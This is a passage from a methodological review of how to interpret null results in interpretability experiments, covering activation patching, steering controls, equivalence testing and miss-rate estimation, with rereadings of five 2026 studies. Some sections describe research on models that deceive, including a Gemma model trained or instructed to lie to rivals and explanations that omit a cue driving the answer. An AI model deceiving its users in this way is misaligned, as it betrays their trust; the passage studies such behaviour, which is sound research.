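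Mueller calls this case an anecdote, and the early features may have affected the final prediction by less than the cutoff. The new search also found a feature for a citation format, which may only reflect the texts used. Still, the case shows how measuring only the output can miss the steps that build a state the model uses. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest other internal outcomes to measure, such as how strongly a Name Mover attends to the right name, or the value a probe reads.

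If a patch changes an intermediate step but not the output, the result supports only a claim about that step. Even if the step also affects the output, Mueller advises against concluding that the earlier state does too, unless the step is a bottleneck that every path passes through or the earlier state can set it to any value. A single head or neuron is unlikely to be such a bottleneck.

### Null results that come from the design

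Sometimes the model's internal structure isn't the problem, and the experiment could not have shown an effect in the first place.

*The prompt pair doesn't vary the property.* Patching detects only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Running both denoising and noising doesn't solve this, because both use the same pair. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in the indirect object prompts, denoising and noising ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. But noising ranked none of the four induction heads, which help locate the repeated name, in the top 26, although one of them had ranked second when the corrupted prompts repeated no name. Using several pairs that vary different properties solves this problem.

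*The patch covers one position, but later layers can read the others.* *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested where Qwen3 models store the rhyme for a couplet. For a first line ending in a word such as "bliss", it patched in activations from the same line ending in "joy" and checked whether the second line rhymed with "joy". Patching the line break had no detectable effect in any of six models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Patching the first line's last word had an effect in the models with at least 4 billion parameters, peaking at 0.48 in the smallest of these and 0.74 in the largest.

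Information about the rhyme may still be stored at the line break despite the null result there, because the word "bliss" was still available at its own position and later layers could read it directly. The positive result is also less informative than it looks, because several of the successful examples patched the word in layers 0 to 2, which is almost the same as changing the word in the text. A better test would patch the word in a later layer, with and without also patching the line break. If adding the line break to the patch increased the effect, that position would carry information of its own. The same check applies to the one-site patch of Shih and colleagues, where later heads could still read the shuffled examples.

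*The measure is at its floor or ceiling.* *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) removed single heads from GPT-2 small on two tasks. The model got none of the addition problems right, so no removal could lower its accuracy. On a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt, it was right 99.5% of the time. Accuracy could fall there, but it would not change if a removal made the model less confident in the right word and that word still ranked first.

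The log probability of the right answer could rise or fall on both tasks. Huang chose five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. A drop of 0.412 reduces the right word's probability by about a third, but accuracy would fall only where another word became more likely than the right one.

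In activation patching, accuracy usually starts near its floor for denoising and near its ceiling for noising, so it can miss a small effect in either direction. The logit difference avoids both limits.

*The code changes the wrong thing.* Huang found that an existing implementation set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had mixed its heads together, so it removed a slice of the mixture instead of one head. On the copying task, its effects correlated at only 0.057 with those of the corrected version, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A null result from the faulty code would have been almost no evidence about the head it was meant to remove.

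## Designing a test whose null result is informative

We learn from a null result only if the test would probably have detected the effect. The argument in the first section had two premises. The first was that steering had no effect, and the second was that it would have had one if the model used the direction. Statistics can support the first premise, but the design of the experiment has to support the second, and the researcher has to build in most of that support before seeing any results.

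### State the claim and the smallest effect that would matter

"The model uses truth" is too vague for any result to contradict it. A testable version specifies the direction, the site, the prompts, the outcome and the size of the effect. For example, the claim could be that the differences between true and false statements about cities along the direction u, at the full stop after layer 15, shift the logit difference by at least 1. Directional patching tests this claim directly because the claim is about natural differences, whereas steering would test whether moving activations along u can control the output.

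The size in such a claim is the *smallest effect of interest*, which can be chosen as a fraction of the total effect. For example, if switching the whole prompt moves the logit difference by 8, any effect below 4 would refute the claim that the direction carries most of the signal.

The variation between control runs can also guide the choice of margin. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested whether removing a block from an image classifier reduces accuracy more than a scrambled change of the same size. They chose a margin of 0.10 percentage points of accuracy after a pilot but before the main runs, partly because ten scrambles of the same change typically gave results spread over 0.17 points. They also warn that a fixed margin favours models in which every effect is small. Removing a block from their smallest model lowered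 accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, so the margin was about 30% of the effect.

### Patch the whole state first

A useful first step is to replace the entire state at the site before testing a single direction. If the output changes, the site matters on these prompts and this measure can detect its effect. The size of the change is then a reference for judging the direction's effect. If nothing changes, a null result for one direction at the same site adds little information. The next step is to try other sites or look for the redundancy and compensation described in the previous section.

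This patch needs its own control, because a state may change the output just because it comes from another run. The control is a patch from a second source run with the same value of the property as the base run. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of how models settle on an answer while reasoning, swapped in states from mentions of candidate answers. A state from another mention of the same candidate left that candidate in place in 98.2% of cases, and a perturbation of matched size had almost no effect. The effect of swapping in a different candidate's state therefore depended on which candidate it was.

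*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether models' explanations of their answers draw on a cue that the explanations rarely mention. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then patched activations from the answering run into the explaining run. Activations from a run with the original cue moved the explanation measure by 0.194, and activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which cue was used.

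### Run a positive control as subtle as the target

A *positive control* is a case with a known effect, run through the same pipeline as the target. If the control fails, a null result on the target is uninterpretable. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* planned such a control for its steering method. It steered the model towards a different candidate at the position where the model writes its answer, and none of 400 answers changed. The paper therefore recorded its steering result as uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion.

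Success on an easy control task is weak evidence that steering could work on a harder one. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to correct a language model's medical errors and used refusal as its control. Steering did change refusals, but whether the model refuses is settled at the first token it generates, while a medical answer may depend on several steps of reasoning. The paper therefore treats the control as a check that the code works, not as a match for the difficulty of the medical task. It identifies no multi-step reasoning task that could serve as a control for this kind of steering.

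In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran two controls of different difficulty through a strict test of difference-of-means vectors. A vector for continuing English text in French passed in both models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-14B. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen, where its mean effect was 1.12, compared with 12.5 for the language vector. The language control alone would have shown that the test could detect a very large effect in Qwen, but not whether it could detect smaller ones.

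A simple way to make a control subtle is to take a vector that works and reduce its dose until its effect falls to the smallest effect of interest. The control should use the same number of prompts and the same scoring as the real test. It should also resemble the target in how many token positions the information occupies and how much text the model writes before the effect can appear.

### Sweep dose, layer and sign

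In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model while it wrote stories. They took the steering direction from a probe that predicted whether the next event would change the relationships between characters. They steered toward and away from such events at strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 standard deviations of the natural activation values along that direction. At 16 and 32, the share of these events rose and fell as intended, so an experiment that stopped at 8 could have reported a null result.

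A steering sweep should cover two ranges of doses. Doses within the natural range of the model's activations test whether the model uses the direction. Larger doses test whether the vector can have any effect at that site, but an effect at those doses is evidence that the vector can control the behavior rather than that the model naturally uses it.

The best layer to steer differs between models, so a layer borrowed from one model could easily be wrong for another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj first scanned every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1, then scanned nine layers around the best one with coefficients from −2 to 2. The chosen layers were 35–52% of the way through three of the models but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

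Searching this many settings will turn up some effects by chance, so Raj chose the layer and dose on one set of questions and measured the effect on another. The mean gain hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.124. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, without looking at any intervention results. This was layer 2 or 3, close to the words of the cue. Eftekharizadeh concedes that this rule finds where a model encodes the cue most literally, which may not be where the model uses it. The rule guards against chance effects, but it weakens a null result because the test may have missed the right layer. Choosing the site by whole-state patching on separate prompts avoids both chance effects and testing the wrong layer.

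### Add matched control directions

A *matched control direction* shows how much the output changes when the vector is unrelated to the concept. The 2026 studies used three main kinds.

| Control | How to build it | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | Draw a random direction and give it the length of the steering vector | The size of the added vector |
| Shuffled labels | Swap the positive and negative examples in a random half of the pairs, rebuild the vector and rescale it | The texts and the method of building the vector |
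| Same disruption | Scale a random direction until it changes next-token predictions on unrelated text as much as the steering vector does | General damage to the model |

The third kind is useful because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

Random vectors often have effects of their own. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, between 40% and 72% of random directions at each layer passed the test for a consistent effect on the text, though none produced the assistant persona. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In one model, the scores with all three chosen vectors fell within or near the range that 20 random vectors produced. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that its language vectors beat random ones in every comparison,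 but some larger Qwen models drifted towards English under random vectors too. A single random vector, which is all that Jung and colleagues used, is therefore a weak control.

Raj compared 109 steering settings with 20 controls of each kind. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while the average for each kind of control was between −0.011 and 0.014 in every model.

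This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so to first order the controls' effects average to zero however large each one is. It is fairer to compare steering's effect with the spread of the controls' effects. In Llama 3.1, steering's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the same-size controls in 91% of settings, but exceeded the same percentile of the shuffled-label controls in only 53%.

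Luo and colleagues found that shuffled labels are so hard to beat partly because the shuffled vectors lie largely along the steering vector they are supposed to be controls for. In the earlier example with three numbers, the two questions gave the differences (0, 3, −1) and (0, 5, 1), and the steering vector was their mean, (0, 4, 0). Swapping the labels of the first question gives (0, 1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the steering vector. Swapping the second gives (0, −1, −1), with a cosine of −0.71, and swapping both gives the steering vector's exact opposite.

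More pairs don't necessarily solve this. If dᵢ are the individual differences and u is the direction of their mean, the typical size of the cosine is about

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels, because random swaps shrink the part along u and the whole vector at the same rate. For a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues predicted 0.61 and measured 0.58. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5.

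Luo and colleagues matched all their controls for disruption and drew 320 of each kind. The real vector moved the logit difference by 4.23. Random directions moved it by 1.12 on average, and none had as large an effect as the real vector. Four shuffled-label vectors did, which was enough for the real vector to fail the strict threshold, but all four had cos similarities above 0.80 with it. Failing to beat shuffled labels can therefore mean that the controls contain the concept. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines along with the result, which takes no extra runs of the model.

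The same ambiguity affects Eftekharizadeh's most striking result. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a direction for the cue had a larger effect than removing random directions that matched the natural spread of the activations. Directions built from scrambled cue labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect. This is a good reason not to attribute the whole effect to the cue, but if the scrambled directions overlapped with the real one, part of the 61–76% was also due to the cue.

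In directional patching and projection, vectors of equal length don't make equal changes, because the change depends on the activation's value along each direction. Eftekharizadeh measured the changes and found that patching the cue direction in another model changed the activation roughly 3 times as much as one kind of control did and 12 times as much as the other. Researchers should report the size of each change.

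When a steering test gives a null result, the random-vector controls show how small an effect it could have detected. If random vectors of the same size as the steering vector move the score by up to 5 points in either direction, the test can't distinguish a real effect of 3 points from the effect of a random vector. If neither the steering vector nor any random vector changes anything, the vectors may be too small or the code may not be working.

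### Compare with a randomised network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and proposes running the whole analysis on a network with random weights as a similar check. In its example, a probe on a version of BERT, a small language model, with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

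Other baselines keep more of the trained model. Resetting the weights of a single block tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned. Randomly rotating the activations at one layer tests whether the particular directions matter. Repeating the experiment on partly trained versions of the model shows when in training the effect appears. Several of these baselines require no retraining and only about one extra run of the model.

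Running the test on a randomised network shows how often it gives false positives, since the network contains no learned mechanism to find. This can't show how often the test misses a real mechanism, so it does not replace the positive control.

### Fix the analysis in advance

In a Registered Report, researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they know the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, cites a comparison in which 44% of Registered Reports had positive results, compared with 96% of standard papers. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from selective publication and how much from flexible analysis, but either would make published effects misleading.

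An effect found on the questions used to settle a design may not appear on the test questions, and Eftekharizadeh's data contain a small example. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the design questions, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, which Eftekharizadeh analysed only once, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

Flexible analysis can produce null results as well as positive ones. A researcher who hopes for a null result can stop after a few prompts, average over types of prompt that respond in opposite ways, or count changed answers when a logit difference would have shown a shift. The plan should specify the number of prompts, how to group them, which metric to use, and what the researcher will conclude if the positive control fails.

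A plan also lets us check whether the test can succeed at all. When we rank a vector's effect among those of B control directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Luo and colleagues began with 100 directions of each kind and a threshold of 0.01. Correcting for three kinds of control raised the smallest possible p-value to 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have passed.

### Why a large p-value does not show absence

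A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the true effect were zero. A large p-value means the data are compatible with zero effect, but they may be equally compatible with an effect that matters.

Suppose we add a steering vector on 400 questions and 40 answers change, 21 towards "true" and 19 towards "false". That is a net shift of 0.5 percentage points towards "true", with a p-value of 0.75. With 1,600 questions and the same proportions, 84 answers change towards "true" and 76 towards "false", and the p-value is 0.53. Neither result is close to significant, but the second experiment rules out a much wider range of effect sizes.

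An *equivalence test* makes the difference visible by reversing the burden of proof. As *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets out, we choose a margin δ beforehand and take as the null hypothesis that the true effect Δ is at least that large:

H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ, against H₁: |Δ| < δ.

We then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one of the null hypothesis Δ ≤ −δ and one of Δ ≥ δ. If we reject both hypotheses, we conclude that the effect lies inside the margin. We reject both exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. We use a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because each test uses 5%.

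In our example, the margin is 3 points. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0, and a tenth of these contributions are nonzero, so the standard deviation is about √0.10 = 0.316. With n questions, the standard error is 0.316/√n, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| | 400 questions | 1,600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
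| Standard error | 1.58 points | 0.79 points |
| 90% interval | −2.1 to 3.1 | −0.8 to 1.8 |
| Inside ±3? | No | Yes |
| Chance of passing if the true effect is zero | 20% | 97% |
| Chance that an ordinary test misses a true effect of 3 points | about 50% | about 3% |

With 400 questions, the experiment was unlikely to support a claim of no effect, even if the true effect was zero. With about 950, it would have had an 80% chance of supporting that claim if the true effect was zero.

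Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the interval. Otherwise, someone with 400 questions could see the interval, set the margin at ±3.2 and declare success. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) handles this well. It reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would have passed, but only as a bound on the effect. It calls a result inconclusive when that bound is wider than any reasonable smallest effect of interest.

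A result of exactly zero also needs a confidence bound. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports no truthful answers in 1,000 steered trials in one condition, which still allows a true rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. A zero can also come from a measure too coarse to detect small effects. When Eftekharizadeh edited the cue direction, most explanations stayed word for word the same, because a small shift in probabilities rarely changes which token ranks first. Eftekharizadeh therefore tested equivalence only on the probabilities.

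Passing an equivalence test establishes the first premise, that this vector, at this site and dose, has at most a small average effect on these prompts. The model could still use the direction in a way the intervention doesn't affect.

### How far a null result should change our minds

The *miss rate* is the probability of a null result when the model does use the direction. It includes misses due to chance and misses due to any other cause, such as testing the wrong layer or effects that cancel.

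Suppose we think the model is as likely to use a direction as not, and our test gives a null result on 95% of unused directions. Among 200 such directions, we would expect 100 to be used and 100 unused. If the test misses 40% of used directions, it gives 95 null results on the unused ones and 40 on the used ones, so 40 of the 135 null results, or 30%, come from directions the model uses. If it misses only 10%, the share is 10 of 105, or about 9.5%.

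In general, if p is the probability of use before the test and m is the miss rate, the probability after a null result is

pm / (pm + 0.95(1 − p)).

What we should conclude from a null result depends as much on how confident we were beforehand as on the test. If earlier experiments had made us 80% sure that the model uses the direction, a null result from the better test would still leave us 30% sure.

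If a test failed because the vector was wrong, a second test with the same vector will fail for the same reason. Repeating the test therefore helps less than running an independent one. Two null results from independent tests, each with a miss rate of 40%, would reduce an even chance of a real effect to 15%.

### Estimating the miss rate

Researchers can estimate the miss rate by running the complete test on directions known to have about the smallest effect of interest and counting how many it misses. If it misses 5 of 50, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22%. For miss rates in that range, a null result would lower the probability that the model uses the target direction from 50% to between 3% and 19%.

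Researchers can also plant directions of known strength. Luo and colleagues built vectors with a chosen cosine to the gradient of the outcome, from 0.02 to 0.20, and gave them all the same disruption. They counted a level as detected if at least three of its four vectors beat the 95th percentile of every kind of control. Only 0.20 passed. The real vector against sycophancy, which clearly worked, had a cosine of about 0.15, so the test would probably have missed a planted vector as good as the real one. When random directions were the only controls, the detection limit was between 0.05 and 0.07, even under a stricter threshold. The miss rate therefore depends on the whole procedure, including the choice of controls.

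Calibration can also show that a null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested whether measurements of small networks during training could identify networks that would respond alike to a later change in training. The measurements did no better than a placebo. Truong then planted a signal of increasing strength, and the test detected it only when it was much stronger than the matching signal in the real measurements. The calibration therefore seems to rule out only a strong signal of the planted kind, since the test would have missed one as weak as the measured signal. Truong draws the stronger conclusion that insensitivity is an unlikely explanation for the null result.

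Even a careful estimate of the miss rate may not apply to the direction being tested. We usually know about a direction because somebody steered with it successfully, so known directions are easier to detect than typical ones. Planted directions have the form the test is designed to detect, while the model may spread information over several positions or store it nonlinearly. Suppose half of the directions a model uses resemble the planted ones, and the test misses 10% of these and all of the others. The overall miss rate is then 55%, and a null result lowers the probability that the model uses the direction from 50% to 37%, instead of the 9% implied by a 10% miss rate.

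It helps to use several kinds of control, including some whose effects only a different method, such as patching, could find. The estimate is still best treated as a lower limit on the miss rate.

### "Not established" and the charge of unfalsifiability

Eftekharizadeh proposes an asymmetric rule for reporting causal tests. A positive result must beat its matched control before it can count as evidence of use, and even then it isn't sufficient. A failed test supports only the conclusion that use was "not established" for the particular intervention, site, outcome and strength tested. Luo and colleagues read failures in their own test the same way.

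One objection is that causal claims become unfalsifiable if every null result means only "not established", because a defender can always suggest another layer or a nonlinear encoding.

The standard does discriminate, which partly answers the objection. Of Eftekharizadeh's four models, three failed and one passed on one type of intervention, although that pass is hard to interpret because the edits along the cue direction were larger. The test also rejected an inference in Llama-3.2-3B that a comparison with random directions would have allowed. But these results show only that we can reject evidence for a causal claim. They don't show that the claim is false, so the objection still stands.

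No finite set of failed searches can refute the claim that the explanation uses the cue somewhere, so "not established" is the right description when those searches fail. A null result can refute a bounded claim, such as a prediction that natural differences along u shift the logit difference by at least 1. If directional patching gives a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.3 on the prompts in question, the prediction is false, and "not established" would understate the result.

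The rule also treats all null results alike, though one from a test with a 10% miss rate is much stronger evidence than one from a test with a 40% miss rate. A better report would keep "not established" as the default and add the interval, the smallest effect of interest and the estimated miss rate. Anyone who then defends the claim by moving it to another layer should say what result there would count against it.

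## Five published null results, reread

Five studies from 2026 report that steering failed in at least one model, even though the researchers could read the relevant information from the activations or trace it to particular layers. Only one study tested its main null result for equivalence. In two of the five, other doses or layers produced much larger effects.

### Medical reasoning failures

A model may answer a medical exam question correctly on most attempts but reach a wrong answer on others after a long chain of reasoning. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* tests whether steering can correct such failures, which its author calls *overthinking*. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the last token of the finished response distinguished overthinking from correct responses with 81.5% accuracy. The author built steering vectors from the same kind of activation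 and added them while the model answered up to 1,273 test questions. The author tried 29 configurations, varying the vector, its length and the layers, and none raised the model's accuracy significantly.

The main test added one of three failure vectors, chosen for each question, at layer 16 with a length of 1.5. That length is about 17% of the activation's length and, by the author's figures, about 40% of the distance between overthinking and correct activations. Accuracy changed by −0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.4 to 2.0. This interval lies within the 2.5-point margin the author had set in advance, so this configuration passed an equivalence test.

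Most of the others would not have passed, because an interval this wide fits inside the margin only if the estimate is within about 0.3 points of zero. One vector, read at the end of the prompt, raised accuracy by 1.6 points, which is compatible with a true gain of almost 4 points. The paper argues that if the true effect were 2.5 points, the chance of so many results near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵, but this treats the configurations as independent. They share the same questions and often the same vector scaled to different lengths, so one flaw could explain all the results near zero.

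Steering also had an effect, even though it produced no gain. Seven of the 29 configurations significantly lowered accuracy, by 3.0 to 12.1 points. The largest loss came from the average of the three failure vectors, which points from incorrect responses towards correct ones. In three conditions that the author reran, 38–56% of answers changed. Some of those changes may be sampling noise, since unsteered runs ranged in accuracy from 64.0% to 67.4%, and the author doesn't report how many answers change between two unsteered runs.

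The refusal control, described earlier as a check on the code, used layers 26 to 28 and lengths of 2 to 6, so it didn't test whether steering could work at the layer and dose of the main medical test. At best, it raised refusals from 4 of 50 prompts to 9.

Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, as 177 right answers became wrong and 131 wrong ones became right. If the direction carried a signal that caused overthinking, removing it should have raised accuracy. The drop suggests that some correct answers depend on the activation's value along this direction, which is a good reason not to read the null result from steering as evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

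The loss is fragile evidence of use, however:

- The unsteered run used for comparison scored 67.1%, near the top of the usual range, so part of the drop may be luck.
- The author removed ten random directions on 300 questions, and none did as much damage. But with ten controls, ranking the real direction among them can't give a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09.
- In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's value along a random direction is typically only 1/64 of its length. Its value along the overthinking direction may be much larger, in which case the controls changed the activation far less.
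- Zero may be an unnatural value along this direction for any response.

The paper offers two explanations for the loss. Either the overthinking direction overlaps with computation that the task needs, or correct reasoning itself requires the direction. The main evidence for overlap is that 88% of a typical failure vector's squared length lies along the average of the three failure vectors. But this follows from the cosines between the vectors, which average 0.82. Three unit vectors whose pairwise cosines are all 0.82 each have 88% of their squared length along their mean. The 88% therefore shows that the failure vectors resemble one another, not that any of them carries computation the task needs.

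In another experiment, a small network trained to move overthinking activations at layer 16 towards the mean for correct answers raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). Because the intervention was trained, this isn't evidence that the model naturally uses the site this way, but it suggests that some change at layer 16 can help.

The study did not include activation patching and lists path patching as untested. Its null result supports the claim that one way of steering, at one layer and strength, changes average accuracy by less than 2.5 points. The model's reasoning may still use the direction.

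### A variable that probes can read from early in training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when in training a variable that probes can read begins to affect a model's output. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints from throughout training. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each, on four types of task that contrasted answer formats. Xun fixed the analysis in advance. A check that every checkpoint had different weights exposed a faulty public copy of one model.

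Probes read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. Xun then added each probe's weight direction, scaled to length one, and measured the margin between the logit of the designated answer and the highest other logit. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the effects of random directions of the same length. Four of the other five effects were negative and occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one was in the 12B model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000. With 48 tests, we would expect about one positive and one negative result of that size by chance. Xun found no stage at which steering reliably worked, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable "before they become causal".

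A step of length one was much larger relative to the spread of the activations early in training than at the end. Xun reports the root mean square of the activations' values along the probe direction, which in the 12B model grew from 0.038 at training step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end. Because the standard deviation can't exceed the root mean square, the step of length one was at least 26 standard deviations at first and at least 0.46 at the end. Some early negative effects may simply result from an unnaturally large step.

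The largest effect on the grid was 0.016 logits, which would change the probability of one of two equally likely answers by 0.4 percentage points. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the typical effect of a random vector was larger, at about 0.03 logits. When neither the probe direction nor random directions have much effect, a step of length one may be too short to control the output along almost any direction.

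Xun defends the weak intervention with three arguments. Adding the probe's own direction is the most direct test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering. Using the same step everywhere makes models and checkpoints comparable. Finally, Xun reports that the response stayed flat over a range of strengths, so the step was not too small.

The first argument is sound as a claim about whether probe weights make good steering vectors, but weaker as a claim about whether the model uses the variable, because a probe's weights can point well away from the mean difference. The smallest change that moves the output lies along the gradient, not along the path Xun calls "minimum-energy." Equal lengths did not give equal doses, so they don't make the edits comparable. The flat response curves would be the best evidence against underdosing, but Xun doesn't list the strengths,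 so we can't tell whether they reached the range where steering usually works.

Xun also argues that later layers increasingly ignore the variable. The evidence is that the effect of the step, divided by the typical value along the direction, stayed below 0.11% in the three largest models at the end of training. But this ratio falls whenever natural values grow, even if the output's sensitivity stays the same. To estimate how much natural differences matter, we should multiply the effect of one unit by the natural spread. In the final 12B model, a unit step changed the margin by about 0.0023 logits, so a natural difference of 2.16 would change it by about 0.005. That is strong evidence against a large average effect along this direction, provided the response is roughly linear and opposite effects in the four types of task don't cancel.

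Many of the early checkpoints couldn't have shown natural use. At step 2,000, the 12B model's answer margin predicted the right label with an AUROC of only 0.512. The model was barely doing the task, so there was almost no behaviour for the variable to explain. The final checkpoints are more informative, with AUROCs of 0.968 for the 2.8B model and 0.909 for the 12B model.

Xun describes no activation patching and no case where steering was known to work. For the late checkpoints, the study supports the claim that natural-sized shifts along the probe's weights hardly move the average answer. The variable could still affect the output along another direction or at another site, and a larger shift could control the answer.

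### Betting after realised or paper losses

People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open (a paper loss), such as a fall in the price of a share they hold, than after one they have settled (a realised loss). Economists call this the *realization effect*. Walsh and Barkett, whose "causal lever" reasoning appeared in the first section, looked for a similar distinction in Gemma 3 4B. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation on prompts about paper outcomes from the mean on prompts about realised ones. At layer 18, the realised prompt had the higher value along this direction in 81% of the pairs that asked for a bet or an investment.

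Walsh and Barkett then added the direction at the last token of 648 such prompts. The model had to give a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. They report that the realised and paper versions of these prompts differ by an average of 137 along the direction. The table uses that difference to convert their doses, assuming they measured it along a unit vector, as they did when steering.

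| Length added | Share of the natural gap | Mean change in wager | Mean change in risk preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −0.36 | +11.8 | +0.094 |
| +50 | 0.36 | +7.2 | +0.013 |
| +75 | 0.55 | +8.2 | −0.025 |
| +100 | 0.73 | +15.2 | −0.050 |
| +150 | 1.09 | +12.8 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero for both outcomes at every dose. Wagers rose slightly whether the vector pointed towards "realised" or "paper", so there is no sign that the direction controls them. But only the largest positive dose reached the natural gap, and the one negative dose covered about a third of it. A dose too weak to have a detectable effect in one direction may also be too weak in the other, so the lack of a reversal at the negative dose doesn't rule out weak dosing, as Walsh and Barkett argue it does.

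The mean change in risk preference, by contrast, falls steadily from the negative dose to the largest positive one, so the model chose slightly less risk as the vector pushed it towards "realised". People show the same pattern after losses. The changes are less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale and may well be noise, but Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals, so we can't rule the effect in or out. They also lost about a quarter of the answers at each dose because they couldn't match valid responses.

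The size of the effect steering should have had is also unclear. Walsh and Barkett don't report how differently Gemma bets on the realised and paper versions of the same prompt. Across prompts, wagers were 84 francs higher for each standard deviation along the direction, but after they adjusted for features such as topic and amount, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, a larger gap along the direction didn't predict a larger difference in wagers (correlation 0.07). If Gemma's bets hardly depend on whether an outcome is realised, steering towards "realised" should do little, even if the direction represents the concept perfectly.

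As a control, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each prompt REALIZED or PAPER and steered it along a similar direction. Without steering, the model chose REALIZED 14.0% of the time. That rate rose to 19.8% at +100 and fell to 12.0% at −100. The code therefore probably changed the activations as intended, and the direction may have a small influence on the label.

But this was not a positive control in the sense of the previous section, because nobody knew beforehand that steering could change the label. Gemma's unsteered labels were right only 52% of the time, close to chance, so the model could hardly do the task meant to validate the test. The control also used a vector built from all the prompts, including those it was tested on, and some prompts contained the instruction twice. There were no random vectors for comparison. Given these problems, the change from 14.0% to 19.8% doesn't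 show whether the main test would have detected a modest effect on wagers.

Walsh and Barkett did no patching. Their null result supports only the conclusion that steering at this layer and token produced no consistent shift in wagers. It can't exclude small effects, and it doesn't show that Gemma represents realised outcomes without using them.

### Truth under instructed deception

*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The paper used rewards to train one version of Gemma-2-9B to do this, and instructed another version to lie to rivals. In both versions, a truth probe fitted on ally and rival trials together ranked new rival trials by the bit without error. The paper then steered along this probe's direction at layer 32 of 42, on rival trials only.

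The first doses were at most 8.6% of the median length of the activations. The rewarded version started at the floor described in the first section, never telling the truth, and it kept lying on every trial. The instructed version started above the floor, telling rivals the truth about 20% of the time, but its truth-telling rate stayed between 21.4% and 22.6% at every dose.

The average hid a difference between the two values of the bit. When the bit was 0, the instructed version never told the truth. When it was 1, the unsteered rate was 41.9%, so steering could have raised or lowered it. The author extended the doses to 1.37 times the median length and tested negative doses on the same trials.

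| Dose, as a multiple of the median activation length | Truthful answers when the bit was 1 |
|---|---|
| −1.37 | 36.5% |
| 0 | 41.9% |
| +0.69 | 52.4% |
| +1.37 | 43.1% |

The negative dose lowered the rate and the moderate positive dose raised it, so the vector affected the answers. Site and direction mattered even more than dose. At layer 24, the direction from a probe fitted on both kinds of trial completely controlled the answer at doses of 0.92 and above. A probe fitted only on ally trials gave a much stronger steering direction at layer 32, where it moved the rate between 16.1% and 92.9%. The flat result at small doses was therefore not evidence that the direction lacked an effect on the answer.

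The rewarded version was harder to steer. Steering at layer 32 along the direction fitted on both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even at 1.35 times the median length. This null result is stronger than the first because the ally-only direction did change answers at comparable steering strengths, so the floor alone doesn't explain it.

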